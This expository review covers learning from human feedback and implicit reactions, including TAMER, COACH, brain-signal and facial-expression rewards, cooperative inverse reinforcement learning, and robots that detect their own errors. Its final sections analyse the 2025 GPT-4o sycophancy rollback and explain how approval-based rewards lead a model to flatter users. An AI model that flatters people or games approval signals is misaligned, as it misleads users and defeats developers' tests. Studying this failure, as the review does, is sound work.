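Two older methods, TAMER (2009) and COACH (2017), treat human feedback as a comment on the agent's behavior. They are now mainly of historical interest, but they show most clearly how this differs from adding the feedback to the agent's reward.

A TAMER agent learns to predict what feedback each action will get. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes its assumption that the trainer has a fixed rule in mind, which assigns each action in each situation a −1, 0 or +1. If the agent stores one number, Ĥ, for each action *a* in situation *s*, it can learn the rule like this:

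Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α(h − Ĥ(s, a))

Here *h* is the feedback and α is now the learning rate. This is the simple rule for learning values with praise in place of reward, but the agent uses the result differently, taking the action with the highest predicted feedback, so it doesn't get caught in praise loops. The original method ignored any reward from the task itself. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) later combined that reward with the feedback.

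In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that trainers don't follow a fixed rule when they give feedback. The researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without stepping on green ones. In the first two rounds, some dogs walked straight across the green tiles, some made a needless detour around them, and some took the best route. In the third round, every dog made the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback that trainers gave for the first step of it, on a scale from −50 to 50.

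COACH assumes that feedback reflects an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value of the action, and V is the value of the learner's usual behaviour in that situation. If crossing the green tiles is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10, the detour has these advantages:

| What the dog did before | Advantage of the detour | Mean feedback |
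|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green tiles | +6 | +9.8 |
| Made the detour | 0 | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −4 | −10.8 |

People praised the detour when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise, which a TAMER agent would treat as contradictory evidence about a single number. The advantage doesn't describe their feedback very well either. It predicts neither praise nor blame for a dog that kept making the same detour, but that dog received the lowest average score (though not significantly lower than the dog that had got worse). Perhaps people lose patience with a learner that doesn't improve.

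COACH uses the feedback *f* to change the agent's behaviour directly:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

The numbers θ determine π, the probability of each action, and the last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and criticism moves it the other way. Silence leaves θ unchanged, so a trainer can stop praising a robot once it has learned its task. But a TAMER agent that counts silence as zero can unlearn the behaviour, as MacGlashan and colleagues observed with a real robot. They used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours.

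Both methods also have to deal with the delay in people's reactions. People usually react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are responding to, and MacGlashan and colleagues' robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a single "good" could refer to any of about 20 decisions. COACH assigns the feedback to a decision a fixed number of steps back and spreads some of it over earlier ones. TAMER divides the feedback among recent actions according to how likely each is to have prompted it.

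### Changing the choice instead of the reward

A program can also use the same reaction at different points in learning. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these points. The data came from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow in the prefrontal cortex. The 21 participants had watched a simulated robot arm move a cube or had steered the arm themselves. A decoder used their brain activity to judge whether the arm's latest action was good. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the good actions it finds with how often it is right when it judges an action good, was between 0.67 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

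The researchers then trained a new robot on the recordings. When they added the brain signal to the robot's reward, it learned about as well as a robot trained on the recordings alone. It learned somewhat better when they used the signal to decide which experiences to replay most often, and clearly better when they used it to adjust the estimated values of actions. This advantage shrank as they added errors to the decoder's output, so it probably came from the signal. The signal helped only near the beginning of training.

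This seems to conflict with the gains Kim and colleagues found when they added error-related potentials to the reward. One likely reason is that the studies used different baselines. Kim and colleagues' comparison robots rarely received any reward for the task, so almost any extra guidance helped. The baseline robot in the fNIRS study already learned a lot from its failures, because it used a technique that treats a failed attempt as a success at some other goal.

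The fNIRS decoder also learned from labels based on a well-trained program, not on what participants thought of the robot. Santaniello and colleagues labelled an action as good if it was close to what the program would have done, and assumed that participants agreed. If a participant liked the arm to move slowly and keep well away from her glass, they would have labelled the movements she preferred as mistakes. They recognise this problem and want future labels to capture preferences more directly.

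How much a reaction helps also depends on how the robot learns. Dromnelle, Girard and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with the variability in humans reward during simulated human-robot interactions*, simulated a robot that puts red, green and blue cubes into boxes of the same colour. A simulated person congratulates it for useful steps but forgets about one time in ten. The congratulation changes neither the robot's reward nor its stored values. It adds a bonus of 0.1 to that action the next time the robot is in the same situation:

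P(a|s) ∝ exp((Q(s, a) + 0.1 · G(s, a)) / 0.02)

G is 1 if the person congratulated the robot last time and 0 otherwise. The bonus is small, but after division by 0.02 it multiplies the odds of choosing the praised action by e⁵, or about 148. If the robot's seven actions otherwise looked equally good, it would repeat the praised one 96 per cent of the time.

The researchers looked for the number of congratulations beyond which more made no difference:

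| How the robot learns | Congratulations needed |
|---|---|
| Model-free | 300 |
| Model-based (plans ahead) | 50 |
| Switches between the two at random | 20 |
| Switches according to certainty and computing cost | 30 |

Congratulations helped the model-free robot a lot, as it learned slowly without them. The model-based robot learned quickly anyway and gained little from them. The robot that switched between the two methods, according to certainty and the amount of computation required, did as well as the best of the others and needed hardly more computing time than the model-free one. In a harder version, where the cubes had to go into the boxes in a fixed order, the robots that could plan also needed several hundred congratulations. A robot that can plan may therefore cope with an inattentive teacher while the task is easy, but it will need more help as the task gets harder. Dromnelle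 and colleagues did not test criticism or feedback from real people.

### Working out what a cook is making

In the methods so far, the person judges an action and the robot uses that judgement. A robot can instead try to find out what the person wants and then decide which actions would help. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot play a game with the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot does well only if the person gets what she wants, so it has a reason to learn from what she does, and she has a reason to act in ways that inform it.

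This leads to a regress. She has to consider what the robot believes about her goal, the robot has to consider what she believes about its beliefs, and so on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoid it with a model from research on teaching. The person is pedagogic, which means that she takes into account what her actions will tell the robot. The robot is pragmatic, which means that it knows this and interprets her actions accordingly. In simplified form:

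P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β · Q(action, goal))

new belief(goal) ∝ P(action | goal) · old belief(goal)

Q is how well she and the robot can expect to do if she takes the action, given her goal and the robot's current beliefs. The number β sets how consistently she chooses the better action. Q depends on how the robot will interpret her, and that interpretation depends on Q, so the program has to find a Q and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

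In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a woman cooking with a robot wants soup, but the robot thinks she probably wants salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs chopped spinach, which would spoil the soup, and soup needs puréed tomatoes, which only the robot can make. On her second turn, the woman does nothing.

A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person it works with acts as if it already knew her goal. Under that assumption, she could want salad and still wait, leaving the spinach to the robot, so the robot learns very little from seeing her wait. A pragmatic robot assumes that she is trying to make her goal clear, so it expects her to chop the spinach if she wants salad.

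Suppose, for example, that the robot assigns soup a 20 per cent probability, that β is 5, and that she can only wait or chop spinach. If she wants soup, waiting is worth 1 and chopping is worth 0. If she wants salad, chopping is worth 1, and the literal robot estimates the value of waiting at 0.95, while the pragmatic robot estimates it at only 0.5.

| Robot | Chance that she waits if she wants salad | Chance that she waits if she wants soup | Belief in soup after she waits |
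|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 44% | 99% | 36% |
| Pragmatic | 8% | 99% | 77% |

The same pause leaves the literal robot expecting salad and persuades the pragmatic one to make soup.

With four recipes and a β of 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the pair with ordinary inference. When the person chose much more erratically (β = 1), the pairs succeeded 29 and 24 per cent of the time. In the pair with ordinary inference, the simulated person also ignored what the robot believed, so some of the difference may come from better teaching rather than better interpretation. The simulated person followed exactly the rule that the robot assumed, which real people may not do. Fisac and colleagues point out that two partners can settle on different conventions, for example about whether pressing a red button means a request for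 the red object or the blue one.

Fisac and colleagues' robot observes a person's actions but not their face. An engineer could add a wince to the robot's observations by specifying how likely a wince is under each goal the person might have, though finding those probabilities would be the hard part.

### Learning what a face means

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to learn such a relationship from data. Earlier researchers had usually asked people to teach with their faces, or had assumed that a happy face meant a reward. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They told the 17 participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research, and paid them according to how well a simulated taxi did. The taxi earned 6 points for picking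 up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants therefore had a reason to care how the taxi did, and the researchers knew what each event was worth to them.

A neural network learned to predict these rewards from facial and head movements alone, with no information about what the taxi was doing. The researchers combined its predictions over a whole session to work out which of the six possible rankings of the three kinds of object best explained the person's reactions. The network did better than chance. When the six authors tried the same task with the objects disguised, five scored above chance, but only one did so convincingly.

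The researchers then let the taxi learn live from 10 new people. In 9 sessions it beat a taxi that moved at random, and 7 sessions ended with the most weight on rewards that led to the best behaviour. A taxi that had learned nothing and had an even chance of beating the random one would do so in 9 or more of 10 sessions only about 1 per cent of the time. Still, a random taxi is a weak comparison. The network also transferred to a robot sorting rubbish. Averaged over participants, its ranking of eight robot movements correlated well with the correct one (0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1).

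### When the face gives nothing away

People talking to a robot may react much less visibly than participants in the taxi experiment, who had money at stake and nothing to do but watch. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), 40 people each had six conversations about recipes with a Furhat robot. The robot sometimes interrupted them, made irrelevant comments, or told them too much or too little. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. They reported a mistake in 27 per cent of exchanges.

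None of the programs that Janssens and colleagues trained could detect these mistakes from video of the participants. The best scored 0.48 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same method scored 0.78 on short internet clips of obviously confused people, so it could recognise confusion when people showed it.

Human judges did no better. Seventeen people watched 20 silent clips from the conversations and were right 56 per cent of the time on average. Since 14 of the 20 clips contained no mistake, answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70 per cent. The judges didn't agree with each other either. The participants had evidently noticed mistakes without showing it in a way others could recognise. The button may have contributed to this, as Janssens and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who can report a mistake has less need to show it on their face. The robot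 also never responded to anyone's expression.

This is a problem for any robot meant to learn from its partner's face, including Lowe and colleagues'. Their hypothesis assumes that a partner's expression matches what he feels. In these conversations, a neutral face was weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

People also differ in how they react. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) recorded brain activity from 25 people as they watched or controlled agents in three tasks. Decoders had an average F1 score of 67 per cent when they distinguished good from poor performance, and 46 per cent when they distinguished three levels. Generalising to new people was difficult, but a small amount of data from the new person raised the scores by 17 per cent for two levels and by 41 per cent for three. A home robot might therefore need a short calibration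 with each member of the household. Cui and colleagues expect the same for systems that read faces, and warn that a system may work badly for groups who are rare in its training data.

Another remedy is for the robot to ask people whether something has gone wrong. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025), a robot arm handed people parts for a bench and packed objects into boxes while a program monitored their faces and speech. If a reaction suggested a mistake while the robot was moving or just after it had moved, the robot stopped and asked a question such as whether everything was going according to plan. Half of the 28 participants worked with this robot, and the other half worked with one that waited for them to report mistakes.

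| | Robot that watches and asks | Robot that waits for a report |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, bench | 8.98 s | 11.22 s |
| Delay, packing | 4.78 s | 6.74 s |
| Mistakes detected, bench | 100% | 100% |
| Mistakes detected, packing | 100% | 91.7% |

With the robot that asked questions, people's reactions revealed 38.5 per cent of the mistakes in the bench task and 53.8 per cent in the packing task, and people reported the rest. They also seemed to report mistakes sooner to this robot, perhaps because its questions had shown them that it could correct itself. For the bench task, the paper gives p = .038 for this difference, but its t value of 1.84 corresponds to about .07 in a two-sided test. Participants didn't seem to mind unnecessary questions.

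This is the best evidence that a robot can use a person's spontaneous reactions while working with them. The robot succeeded where Janssens and colleagues' programs failed partly because it had data on its own recent actions and could hear people, and because its physical mistakes got in their way.

Asking doesn't completely solve the problem of politeness, however. One participant felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong. When someone says that all is well, the program temporarily becomes less sensitive to that person's face. If the person said so only to be polite, the robot could then overlook facial reactions that would have shown it had made a mistake.

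### Learning to please

An agent rewarded for pleased reactions will learn to produce them, which it can sometimes do without doing the job well. Better detection of reactions can make this problem worse. The robot arm with the heaviest weight on its brain signal may have been a mild case, since it upset its observers less by accomplishing less. Language models have many more ways to please people than a robot arm does.

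In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI trains its models with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

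OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give an honest reply or a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest reply 1 and the flattering one 0.6. Users give a thumbs-up to 50 per cent of the honest replies and 80 per cent of the flattering ones.

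| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs-up rate | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Training favours the honest reply until ratings make up about 57 per cent of the total, and the flattering reply above that share. A model can therefore learn to flatter people without anyone deciding that it should. Each new signal can look like an improvement by itself, as OpenAI says its changes did.

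OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so they partly measured the reaction the model had learned to produce. In the example, the flattering reply would win such a trial by 80 to 50. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

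The case is strong evidence that a model trained partly on people's approval can become sycophantic without its developer noticing in time. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report the effect of removing only the ratings. OpenAI also mentions that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

Training a model on users' emotions instead of their ratings would still reward it for pleasing them. For instance, a developer could have one language model play a user and report how the user feels after each reply, then train another model to improve those feelings. A simulated user doesn't get tired of answering and need not hide its feelings out of politeness, but if it reports feeling better when the model agrees with it, the model will learn to agree. To detect this, the developer would have to give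 some simulated users false beliefs that they are attached to, then measure both how the users feel and how often the model corrects those beliefs. If the users' mood improves while the model corrects them less often, it has learned to please them.

### What might prevent it

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the case, also described plans to change training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. These responses are sensible, but neither statement includes evidence of how well they work. Testing also only detects sycophancy and doesn't remove the model's incentive to please people.

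Some evidence supports giving reactions less weight, since the robot arm did best with a moderate weight. But the best weight differed even between two similar experiments, and in the business plan example it depends on how much users like flattery. A developer would have to find the best weight again for each task and perhaps for each group of users.

Cui and colleagues' method offers some protection because it learns what reactions mean from people whose real interests are known, so a smile that often accompanies a crash would not count as a good sign. But this protection may fail once the agent can influence the smiles. A taxi that learned to amuse its passengers would produce smiles unlike those in the training data, and the network could not distinguish them. Cui and colleagues also warn that a person who knows a robot adapts to faces could put on expressions to manipulate it.

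In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot's reward depends on whether the person gets the outcome she wants, not on her reaction. If she wants soup, flattering her does not increase the robot's reward. The method depends on the robot having a good model of how her behaviour relates to her goals. If the model assumes that people always smile when they get what they want, the robot may serve her salad, see a polite smile and wrongly conclude that she wanted salad.

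Stiber and colleagues' robot uses reactions in the most limited way. A frown only prompts the robot to ask a question, and the person's answer determines whether it corrects what it did. Reactions don't count as rewards or penalties, so the robot has no incentive to keep people smiling. Similarly, a robot that carries tables could stop when its partner winces and ask whether the table is about to hit the door frame.
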